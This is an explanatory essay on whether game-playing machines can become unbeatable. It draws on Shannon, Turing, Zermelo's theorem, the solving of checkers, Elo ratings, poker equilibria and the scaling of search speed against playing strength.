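# Will machines become unbeatable at games? Speed, endurance and unlimited practice compared with human limits

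## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Programmers have tested artificial intelligence on games since about 1950, and in several games their programs now beat the best people. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) recounts how IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games in May 1997. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the East Asian board game Go, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the methods behind such programs, lists other breakthroughs in backgammon, checkers, poker and the video game StarCraft.

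Long before any of these matches, people argued that machines would inevitably become unbeatable. In the strongest version of the argument, whoever finds better moves in the time available wins. A machine examines more moves per second than a brain can, plays as carefully at the end of a long day as at the start, and can play more practice games than a person could in a lifetime. Biology keeps human limits roughly fixed, while engineers keep raising the machine's. The machine therefore eventually overtakes the best human, and the gap keeps widening after that.

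### Where the argument comes from

Edgar Allan Poe gave a crude version of the argument in an 1836 essay in the Southern Literary Messenger. His subject was the Turk, a mannequin seated at a cabinet, which the showman Johann Maelzel exhibited in America as a chess-playing automaton. Poe emphasized that the Turk sometimes lost, and concluded that a man was hiding inside. A pure machine, he wrote, "would always win", because once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine can play chess, he need only extend it to win one game, and extend it again to win them all.

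Poe was right that a man was hidden inside the chess machine, but the mathematician Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that his reasoning was bad. Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally. That assumption needs an argument, and Poe gave none.

Shannon's own ambition was a program that played a tolerably good game. He thought such a program would have four advantages over a person:

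- speed in individual calculations;
- freedom from errors, except those due to deficiencies in the program;
- freedom from laziness, where people are tempted to play an instinctive move without analysing the position;
- freedom from "nerves", by which he meant the blunders people make out of over-confidence in won positions and defeatism in lost ones.

He weighed these against the human mind's flexibility, imagination, and capacity for induction and learning. Only one of the four advantages he listed for the machine is about speed, and the other three are about steadiness. In a shorter article of the same year, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), he expected "speed, patience and deadly accuracy" to give the machine an advantage even over the person who had written its program, if both sides had equal time.

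Shannon did not list practice among the machine's advantages. He counted learning as a human advantage and called the failure to learn from mistakes the machine's chief weakness, because its play would improve only when somebody improved the program. He had considered a higher-level program that would adjust the first one according to its results, but judged the methods then available impractical. He also noticed that steadiness has a drawback. A fixed program makes the same move whenever the same position arises, so an opponent who finds one winning line can repeat it every time. His remedy was to have the machine choose at random between moves of nearly equal value.

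In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Turing imagined a machine that would spend most of its time on games such as chess, Go and possibly bridge, and would learn from experience under a schoolmaster. He said such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. He thought they would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and not only at chess, and he expected machines to take control at some stage.

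Turing did not think that learning went together with the freedom from error that Shannon attributed to machines, so combining the two may not produce a player without weaknesses. He expected learning machines to make mistakes, and he believed that mathematicians have to make mistakes if they are sometimes to find new methods. The errors of a learning program are also harder to find. A deficiency in rules written by a programmer is in the code, where someone might find it, but a program that learns from experience keeps whatever errors the experience failed to correct, with no record of what they are.

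### Premises and conclusions

Put together, the argument has three premises:

- **Speed.** Machines calculate and react faster than people.
- **Endurance.** Machines do not tire, lose patience or lose their nerve.
- **Practice.** Machines can practise without limit.

People draw conclusions of very different strength from them:

- **Superhuman play.** Machines will beat the best humans.
- **No human wins.** No human will ever beat them.
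- **Carry-over.** The same will hold outside games.

None of the conclusions follows from the premises alone. In 1996, a year before its victory, Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov. It could consider more than 100 million moves a second, and Kasparov's habit of intimidating opponents had no effect on it. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Chess Master Beats Computer* quotes him telling reporters after the fourth game, "I'm exhausted - I'm dead." He still won three games, drew two and lost one. The premises about speed and endurance were already true then. The argument also needs these advantages to produce enough better moves to outweigh whatever the human does better. That can be true of some games and not others, and in chess it became true within about a year.

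The conclusions need to be tested separately. "Superhuman" here means winning clearly more often than not against the best human players under stated conditions. One human win does not refute such a claim. Lee Sedol won a game against AlphaGo in 2016, but AlphaGo's play in that match was still superhuman. It would count against the conclusion if, in some game, strong programs with plenty of computing power and practice kept losing to the best people or only broke even over a long series. The stated conditions matter because if a program wins only when it may react faster than any hand can move, the result is real, but we may learn very little from it about the program's judgement.

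The claim that no human will ever win is much easier to disprove, because one human victory over the best current program under the normal rules is enough. A winning method that other people can repeat would be even stronger evidence. When Lee retired in 2019, he spoke of "an entity that cannot be defeated", and CNN (2019) reported that he attributed his own win to a bug in the program. He may well be right about the bug, but a loss caused by a bug still counts against the claim.

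Lee was also using "cannot be defeated" loosely. Strictly, an unbeatable player never loses to *any* opponent, including other machines. By then a self-taught version of AlphaGo had beaten its predecessor by 100 games to none, according to the Inquirer's *Go grandmaster says computers 'cannot be defeated'*. That predecessor had looked close to invincible to people. The program Lee faced is better described as "unbeatable in practice", meaning that people do not in fact win.

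A long winning streak is weaker evidence that a program is unbeatable than it seems. A program with a fixed 3% chance of losing each game would still get through 100 games without a loss about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so a streak of 100 cannot rule out a weakness of that size with much confidence. The calculation also assumes that the games are independent and the opponents ordinary, so it does not cover an opponent who spends months looking for one particular flaw.

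Carry-over from games to other work was the purpose of computer chess from the start. Shannon admitted that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped it would act as a "wedge" for problems that were, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages, making strategic decisions in simplified military operations and orchestrating a melody. Evidence against carry-over would be work that people still do better than machines with all three advantages of speed, endurance and unlimited practice, or machines whose skill collapses once the task differs from the one they practised. Someone can consistently accept that machines will win every board game ever invented and still reject carry-over, because of what a game is.

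### Games, and how programs play them

A *closed game* has a limited set of moves and fixed rules that determine the result. Shannon picked chess partly because the problem was "sharply defined" both in the moves it allows and in its goal, checkmate. An *open-ended task* is work whose rules, options or measure of success nobody has fully specified in advance. Running a company and choosing a research question are open-ended tasks because they lack the sharp definition that made chess a good place to begin.

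Closed games differ in what the players can see. In a game of *perfect information*, such as chess or Go, both players see the whole state of the game. In a game of *imperfect information*, such as poker, some of it is hidden, so players have to act without knowing their opponents' cards. A game can have perfect information and still involve chance, as in backgammon, where both players see the entire board but roll dice. Chess has neither hidden information nor chance, and game theorists can prove that in such a game either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw, although the proof does not provide the moves.

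Most strong programs for board games choose their moves by *search*, which means examining possible continuations first. In a small example from Shannon's paper, White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and each of the nine resulting positions has a score, with higher scores better for White. White assumes that Black will always pick the reply that is worst for White, so the three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one worth +1. Programmers call this rule *minimax*, and it works however many moves ahead the program looks.

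The tree of possible moves grows too fast to search far ahead. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives around a thousand possibilities and three moves by each side about a billion. Even at a millionth of a second per position, which Shannon thought very optimistic, examining a billion positions would take more than 16 minutes per move. He contrasted this with an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master chose his move after considering 44 positions in all.

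Shannon's answer was to give the machine two hand-written rules. The first scored a position without playing it out, counting nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The second decided which moves were worth exploring, giving priority to checks and captures. This was the basic design of chess programs for decades. Plaat traces the pairing of search and evaluation from the early 1950s to Deep Blue.

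Minimax search, which tries every move, worked poorly in Go. In 2006 a better method appeared, *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples lines of play at random. Plaat, who had grown up with minimax, says this upset his view of the field, because a program that deliberately skips moves can miss a deep attack behind a harmless-looking one. The new method still played Go much better. Since a program can play very well and still overlook things, extending the same methods may not turn superhuman play into unbeatable play.

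AlphaGo then replaced the hand-written judgements with learned ones. It used two *neural networks*, which are programs whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers slightly, over and over, until the outputs improve. Google's *AlphaGo* describes a "policy network" that selects the next move to play and a "value network" that predicts the winner. According to The Verge, as quoted by The Robot Report, the policy network reduces the number of moves the search has to consider, and the value network means it doesn't have to play every line out to the end.

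Good judgement can make up for a large disadvantage in speed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind's program AlphaZero won chess games against Stockfish while evaluating about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's roughly 70 million.

The networks can learn from human examples, and AlphaGo's began with 30 million moves from games between people. They can also learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which the program tries something, receives a signal for how well it went, and becomes more or less likely to do it again. Turing sketched this idea in 1951, when he imagined a schoolmaster teaching a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A program learning a closed game needs no schoolmaster, because the rules determine who won. In *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning, a program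 practises against copies of itself. This makes the practice premise strong, because the program never runs out of opponents.

### Measuring strength

Chess players measure strength with the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

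expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program rated 200 points above a grandmaster should score around 76 points in 100 games, since 10^(−200/400) is about 0.32 and 1/1.32 is about 0.76. The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. AlphaGo's 4–1 result against Lee is a score of 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, though an estimate from only five games is very imprecise.

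Ratings are relative to the pool of players who produced them. If a program has played only other programs, the difference between its rating and a grandmaster's official rating doesn't mean much. The formula that predicts results from ratings is also only a model, and statistical tests suggest that weaker chess players win more often than it predicts.

The expected score never reaches 1, however large the rating lead. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The score also doesn't distinguish draws from losses, so it can't establish whether a machine is unbeatable. A program that scores 99 out of 100 may have drawn twice and never lost, or it may have lost once. A player who draws every game never loses but scores only 0.5.

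## What it would take to be unbeatable

A machine could win every game it has ever played and still be beatable, because its record covers only the opponents it has faced and the moves they tried. In game theory, a *strategy* is a complete plan of play that fixes a move, or the odds of each move, for every situation a player could face. A strictly unbeatable player needs a strategy that never loses to any other, including those no opponent has tried yet.

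No rating lead makes a player unbeatable. A player rated 800 points below an opponent still has an expected score of about 1%. If the game has no draws and each game is independent, the weaker player has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of winning at least once in 100 games. A lead of 1,600 points cuts the weaker player's chance to about one in 10,000 per game, but the chance of at least one win in 10,000 games is again about 63%.

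If the game allows draws, these chances are upper limits, because the weaker player's 1% may come entirely from draws. But they are too low for an opponent who can repeat a winning line, as people later did against superhuman Go programs.

### Zermelo's theorem

In some games, at least one player has a strategy that cannot lose, whether or not anyone has found it. By Zermelo's theorem, either one side can force a win in chess or both sides can force at least a draw. The theorem holds from every position in any two-player game with strictly opposed interests, no chance, no hidden information and a finite number of positions.

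The easiest way to see why is to work backwards. We first label every finished position that one side has won. If the player to move can reach a position already labelled as a win for them, we label the current position as a win for them too. If every available move leads to a win for the opponent, we label it as a win for the opponent. We repeat these two steps until we can add no more labels. Any position still without a label is a draw, because the player to move has no winning move but can always avoid the losing ones. The number of positions is finite, so the labelling eventually stops, and we then know whether each position, including the starting one, is a draw or a win for one side.

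Zermelo argued differently. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), who translated his 1913 paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that he mostly wanted to know how long a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He answered that it never takes more moves than there are positions in the game. The mathematician Dénes König found a gap in his proof, and László Kalmár closed it in 1928–29 and gave the clear three-way statement that textbooks now credit to Zermelo. Zermelo left open which kind of position chess starts from, and remarked that chess would lose the character of a game if anyone found the exact answer.

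Schwalbe and Walker show that Zermelo's argument allows for games in which the second player can force a win, so one textbook version of Zermelo's theorem, that the player who moves first cannot lose, is wrong. If best play gives one side a forced win, even a perfect player loses from the other side against a perfect opponent. A machine that has to play both sides can therefore be strictly unbeatable only if the game is a draw with best play. In Go, the usual scoring gives White a number of points ending in a half, so that games do not end level. This means one colour must have a forced win, and no Go program can be strictly unbeatable with both colours.

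So the best a machine can do in a fair game of this kind is never lose. It wins only if the opponent makes a mistake.

### The long road to solving checkers

People claimed that machines had mastered checkers decades before they did. In the early 1960s, a program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a game against a capable player, Robert Nealey. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Sturtevant's lecture slides on the history of game-playing programs, IBM advertised Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Nealey did not win the Connecticut championship until 1966. He also won a rematch against the program, and human champions beat it decisively in 1966.

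The claims grew anyway. Sturtevant collected several of them:

- In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years.
- In 1979 a writer in Omni magazine stated that "computers became unbeatable in checkers several years ago".
- In a book of the same year, Richard Restak called an improved version of Samuel's program virtually unbeatable, even by champions.
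- In January 1980 Martin Gardner reported in Scientific American that the makers of a program at Duke University ranked it about tenth in the world.

Only the last of these ranked a program among the players of its day, and that ranking was the makers' own estimate. The others presented one often-retold win over a good player as if it were proof.

Marion Tinsley, the best checkers player of the time, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook, a program to challenge him. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) reports that Chinook earned the right to play for the world title in 1990 and narrowly lost to Tinsley in 1992. That was thirteen years after Omni had pronounced computers unbeatable. Chinook won two games against him. Engadget's *AIs are better gamers than us, but that's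 OK* counts only seven losses in his career of nearly fifty years, including those two.

In the 1994 rematch Tinsley fell ill and withdrew partway through, and he died eight months later. Chinook took the title, which Sturtevant lists as the first time a computer won a human world championship. The result is poor evidence about which of them was better, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the unfinished match left the question open. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but no number of wins over other people could show that it would have beaten Tinsley. A proof that checkers is a draw with best play could come closer, because a perfect Chinook would then never lose to anyone, and Tinsley did lose, though rarely.

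The group's proof worked from both ends of the game. From the end, their computers labelled every position with one piece on the board as a win, a loss or a draw, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. This is the backward argument for Zermelo's theorem, carried out by machine. The resulting database holds 39 trillion positions. It contains results no person could work out at the board, including a forced win that takes 279 single moves to demonstrate. Sturtevant shows a position that human analysts had considered a win for a hundred years, but which Chinook identifies as a draw with a single database lookup.

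Working from the start of the game, a second program kept track of what still needed proving and sent positions to other programs, which searched forward until they reached the database. Proving that White can hold a draw requires only one adequate White reply to each Black move, so the computers could ignore White's alternatives. Captures are compulsory in checkers, which narrowed the choices further and soon brought the number of pieces down to ten. The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, about one in five million of the 5 × 10^20 possible positions.

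In July 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues announced that checkers is a draw with best play. They call the game *weakly solved*, meaning that they know the result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. In an *ultra-weakly solved* game, only the result is known. Hex, for instance, is a first-player win, but on large boards nobody knows how to force it. In a *strongly solved* game, such as the seed-sowing game awari, the result with best play is known for every position that can arise.

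A weak solution now guarantees that Chinook can play either colour without losing, but not that it will win whenever a win is available. If the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not contain the moves that exploit it, because proving a draw did not require them. The program also stores only the top of the proof and has to recompute the rest during play, at about two minutes a search, so the guarantee holds only if the game allows enough time for these searches.

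A computation that ran on dozens of machines for so many years could contain errors. The group checked its results for consistency, had some parts independently verified, and argued that a single wrong value deep in the tree would almost certainly not change the final result. That seems right to me for isolated errors, but a systematic bug could change the result.

### Draws in computer-assisted chess

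Nobody has solved chess, but correspondence chess gives a good idea of what happens as play gets closer to perfect. Players have days for each move and databases of millions of games to consult, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use any chess program they like, including superhuman engines.

Wins have become rare under these conditions. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* shows that the winner of that event, which began in 2009, won six of his 16 games and drew the rest. In ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, which ended in 2018, three wins were enough. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws, and even those two wins were unusual. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that one opponent apparently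 entered a move wrongly and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from such cases, the remaining 120 games produced one ordinary decisive result. In the 33rd final, which ended in 2025, ten players shared the title.

The same thing happens well below championship level. In ICCF's *WS/MN/B/34*, a 13-player event from 2021–22, the players ranked seventh to eleventh each drew all twelve of their games.

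Edwards (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Correspondence Chess*, describes what trying to win is like now. Against Sergey Osipov in the world final, he had a plan to force Black's b-pawn down the board, and the first part took 37 moves. He believed he could complete it, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules of chess. He tried another way and drew after 119 moves.

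Draws limit how much extra strength can raise a player's rating. A player who won one game in 60 and drew the rest would score 0.508, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of about six points. An engine could be far better than today's at finding good moves and still score barely higher against a well-equipped defender, who may already play well enough to draw almost every game.

These results make it likely that chess is a draw with best play, but they don't prove it. Opponents who consult the same few engines share the same blind spots, so a drawn game may contain mistakes that neither side noticed. When Edwards recently checked his own old correspondence games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. Future engines may find serious errors in the draws of 2022 too.

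### Luck and hidden cards

In games with dice or cards, even a perfect player loses some games. Berliner, the correspondence champion, also wrote a backgammon program, BKG 9.8, which beat the world champion Luigi Villa by seven to one in 1979. Engadget reports that Berliner thought the dice had a lot to do with the win. Luck also makes real differences in skill harder to detect. If one player wins 52% of games, it takes about 2,500 games before that edge is twice the standard error, the usual rough test for ruling out chance. Sturtevant notes that a match could not establish the superiority of a later backgammon program, TD-Gammon, over a champion because it would have required too many games.

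Hidden information adds another difficulty, because predictable players reveal what they are hiding. If a poker player bets big only with good cards, opponents soon stop calling. Good play in such games therefore has to be partly random, and the player has to work out how likely each move should be.

The standard answer is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Against a player who does this, rock is equally likely to win, lose or tie, so its average score is zero if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The same is true of paper and scissors, so even an opponent who knows the strategy in advance can't do better than break even on average.

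If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 per round. That number is the strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much more a best-prepared opponent could gain against it than against equilibrium play. The even mixture has an exploitability of zero, and always playing rock has an exploitability of 1.

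In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy protects only its user's average result, whatever the opponent does. Over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a player who mixes evenly has about a 48% chance of finishing behind, however skilled the opponent is. Mixing evenly also doesn't exploit weak opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, it breaks even on average, while a player who noticed the pattern would win every round. Similarly, Chinook's proof prevents losses but doesn't always provide the moves that punish a mistake.

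The University of Alberta's poker programs narrowly lost a match to the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in 2007, and its program Polaris beat a team of two-player specialists in 2008. Sturtevant credits precise probability calculations, game-theoretic solutions and statistical models of each opponent. In 2015 an Alberta group nearly solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, by computing a strategy with an exploitability very close to zero. When the players take turns as dealer, no opponent can expect to win more than a tiny amount against that strategy over the long run, although an opponent with good cards can still win on a given evening.

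### Why a third player spoils the guarantee

With three or more players, an equilibrium no longer protects the person who plays it. In one example, three people each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nothing happens. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others.

If everyone chooses at random, each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time and loses 2, and receives 1 in half of the rounds, for an average of zero. Nobody can improve on this alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose two players secretly agree to toss one coin and both choose whatever it shows. The third player then never receives anything and is the odd one out half the time, losing 1 per round on average. No strategy, however well calculated, can reduce this loss, because the third player can't predict the coin.

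Two opponents can do this damage without colluding, so tournament rules against collusion don't rule it out. If both always choose heads out of habit, a player who keeps choosing at random loses just as much. The random player could notice the habit and switch to heads, but that means leaving the equilibrium strategy and relying on the habit to continue.

Pluribus beat five world-class professionals at multiplayer no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. Experience Magazine quotes its co-creator Noam Brown, who thought it safe to say "we're at a superhuman level and that's not going to change". He may be right, and match results can support a claim of superhuman play. But they can't show that Pluribus is unbeatable, because the rules of six-player poker don't guarantee that any player can be.

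### How far speed could go

A machine can therefore be guaranteed never to lose only in two-player games with no hidden information and no chance, where best play leads to a draw or the machine can take the side with a forced win. In two-player poker, it can be guaranteed to at least break even on average. Where the rules allow either guarantee, finding a strategy that achieves it is a matter of computation, which raises the question of whether a fast enough machine would find one without any new ideas.

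Faster hardware helped with checkers. The databases for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996, but when the group restarted the project in 2001, the same work took a month. Better methods helped much more. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that storing an answer for every position would have needed about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression, which was impractical at the time. They also estimated that a forward search without databases would have had to examine around 10^21 positions, even under unreasonably optimistic assumptions, and would have taken more than a lifetime. Combining databases with forward search reduced the number of positions to search to 10^14, about ten million times fewer, which was a much larger improvement than hardware made over the same years.

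Chess has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions. If a proof had to cover one in five million of them, the same share as the forward search covered in checkers, it would have to examine at least 2 × 10^33 positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, and a machine five billion times faster would still need more than 60 million years. The share could well be smaller in a larger game, and a better method of proof might shrink it enormously, but then most of the gain would come from the method rather than from the machine's speed.

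## Calculating faster: how search speed becomes playing strength

A faster computer usually plays better chess because it can look further ahead in the time it has for each move, though no computer is fast enough to solve the game. How much better it plays depends on how much of the tree of moves the program can ignore and how well it judges the positions where it stops looking.

### Pruning the tree

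Programmers measure depth in *plies*, and one ply is one move by one side. The earlier example of minimax was two plies deep. Here it is with made-up scores for all nine final positions:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, −2, +3 | −7 |
| C | −6, +5, 0 | −6 |

Plain minimax scores all nine positions, but *alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer by scoring only five. The program first scores the three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. The first reply to B then scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or less after B. That is worse than A whatever the other two replies score, so the program skips them. The first reply to C scores −6, and the program drops C for the same reason.

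The saving depends on looking at good moves first. If the program had started with B, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions, because no reply to C or A is bad enough for White to rule the move out early.

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average (Shannon assumed 30). Plain search to a depth of *d* plies therefore examines 35^d final positions. With perfect move ordering and an even *d*, alpha-beta examines only 2 × 35^(d/2) − 1:

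| Depth in plies | Plain search | Ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3 million |

Plain search must run 35 times faster to look one ply further. With ideal pruning, the same speedup adds two plies, so each ply requires a speedup of √35, or about 5.9. Real programs come close to this. *A short history of computer chess* puts the figure at about five.

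Extra depth helps because the scoring rule is crude. If the search stops just after White's queen takes a pawn, a program that counts pieces scores White as having gained a pawn. Searching one ply deeper may show that Black can take the queen. Engines such as Stockfish reduce this problem by playing out captures and checks before they score a position.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* describes riskier shortcuts that Stockfish also used. One assumes that making a move is always better than passing, which is false in some endgames, where any move ruins the position. Unlike alpha-beta, a shortcut like this can change the answer, so some of an engine's speed comes with an occasional oversight.

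### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. The neural network estimates the result from there, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, and gives each legal move a probability that reflects how promising it looks. The program adds the estimate to the running average for every move along the path, from the perspective of the player who made that move, and starts again from the current position. After thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

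On the way down, the program prefers moves with a high average result, a high probability and few visits so far. In the usual version of this rule, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of times the program has visited the position. The constant c controls how much the program explores.

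Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has an average of 0.05, a probability of 0.2 and only 15 visits, so its score is 0.05 + 0.2 × 10/16, or about 0.18. The program tries B next. Each visit to B shrinks its bonus, so the program goes back to A after a few visits unless B's average improves.

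The program averages its results, so a strong reply by the opponent lowers a move's score only gradually. This is one reason such programs can miss deep attacks. But averaging also makes a single wrong evaluation less harmful than it is in minimax.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who built the chess machine Belle, ran the classic experiments in the late 1970s. He had Belle play 20-game series against a copy of itself that looked one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of about 240 Elo points. The four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170. With only 20 games in a series, either figure could easily be off by 100 points.

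Monty Newborn, who studied chess programs, suggested that each doubling of speed added 100 rating points. If searching one ply deeper takes 5.5 times the speed, which is about two and a half doublings, each ply should add roughly 250 points. Thompson then played versions of Belle that searched four to nine plies deep against each other and found that the gains were smaller than this rule implies at ratings above about 2000, the level of a strong club player.

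Later estimates are lower still. According to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), people thought doubling a program's speed was worth 50 rating points around 2004 and closer to 30 ten years later. With a 30-point advantage, the faster of two otherwise identical programs scores only about 54%.

These figures look like diminishing returns, but part of the decline may come from draws, which limit rating gains between engines as they do in correspondence chess. Even if every doubling of speed brought the same rating gain, equal increases in speed would bring smaller and smaller gains, because each doubling takes twice as much extra speed as the last.

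Hex has no draws, which makes it a cleaner test. Two players take turns placing tokens on a board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had saved versions of them play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice the computation of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar curves for the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

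Jones noticed that a toy model gives the same two-thirds. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to their computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times out of three. With *k* times as many draws, the chance of winning is k/(k+1), which matches the Elo formula for a lead of 400 × log₁₀(k) points, or 120 points per doubling. Jones says the match may be a coincidence. If the model did hold, a player with 100 times the computation would still lose one game in 101.

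On small boards the model must stop holding at some point, because perfect play exists and the best agents reached it. On the 9×9 board, they played about evenly with a program that plays perfectly at that size. But the computation needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If that continued, a 14×14 board would need about 17,000 times as much as a 9×9 board.

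Training can also replace some search. Jones took networks trained on the 9×9 board and let them examine between 1 and 512 positions per move. More search made the same network much stronger, but ten times more training computation made up for about fifteen times less search, down to a search of a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength, since search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to prepare the network for all of them. A developer trains the network once, but the program has to search again at every move, so a slow program with a well-trained network can match a much faster one.

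### When judgement beats speed

Shannon distinguished between programs that search every move to the same depth and programs that follow only the promising ones. *Robots to play games with* (Budd, 2018) explains that he thought the first kind impractical on the computers of his time. For a few decades, faster hardware seemed to prove him wrong. At the 1980 world computer championship in Linz, Belle tied with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence yet that a deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

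Deep Blue took this approach furthest. Its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, describe 30 linked computers with 16 special chess chips in each. When the machine beat Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. At three minutes a move, that comes to 36 billion positions. A plain search of that size would reach not quite seven plies, while one with ideal pruning would reach about 13. In the early 1980s Thompson had roughly calculated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would compete for the world title.

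Speed was not the only factor, though, and the same slides call chip speed "secondary". The designers tried to build in every rule of judgement they could find in chess books, plus rules for every known weakness of computers. IBM also hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin as a consultant. A year earlier, Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov while searching more than 100 million positions a second, and doubling that speed would probably have added at most 100 rating points. Six games are too few to separate the effect of the doubling from that of the added knowledge.

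AlphaZero's matches with Stockfish separate speed from judgement better. In the first, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. chess24 summarized the complaints that Stockfish had too little memory, an odd number of processor cores, and a fixed minute per move that kept it from managing its own time. DeepMind addressed most of these objections in a second match of 1,000 games, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds a move. DeepMind (2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. In that match AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

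The other 839 games ended in draws, so AlphaZero scored 57%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points. But at 50 to 100 points per doubling of speed, being a thousand times slower (ten doublings) should have put it 500 to 1,000 points behind, so its better judgement made up for all of that and a little more.

Comparing positions per second exaggerates the difference in computing power, however. AlphaZero's network needed far more arithmetic to judge each position than Stockfish's hand-written rules did, and it ran on four of Google's specialized chips. The network's judgement also needed some search before it gave AlphaZero an advantage. Budd points out that Stockfish was ahead when both programs had very little time per move, and AlphaZero overtook it as thinking time increased.

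Stockfish's developers have since adopted neural networks while keeping the engine fast. Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Its developers trained it on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and measured a gain of up to 46 Elo points over version 17. Stockfish 19 added up to 44 more. Better software can also have the same effect as faster hardware. Stockfish 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality.

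### How people manage with so few positions

Deep Blue needed less than a millionth of a second to examine the 44 positions that de Groot's chess master considered for a move. Kasparov can hardly have examined many more per move, yet he scored 2½ points out of 6 against Deep Blue in 1997, so he must have chosen very well which moves to look at.

Studies of memory suggest how experts choose. De Groot, and later the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon, showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. Masters put most of the pieces back correctly, while beginners placed only a handful. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the masters lost almost all their advantage, so they did not simply have better memories. Chase and Simon concluded that masters store familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns,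 and recognize each group as a unit. Estimates put the number of groups a master knows in the tens of thousands.

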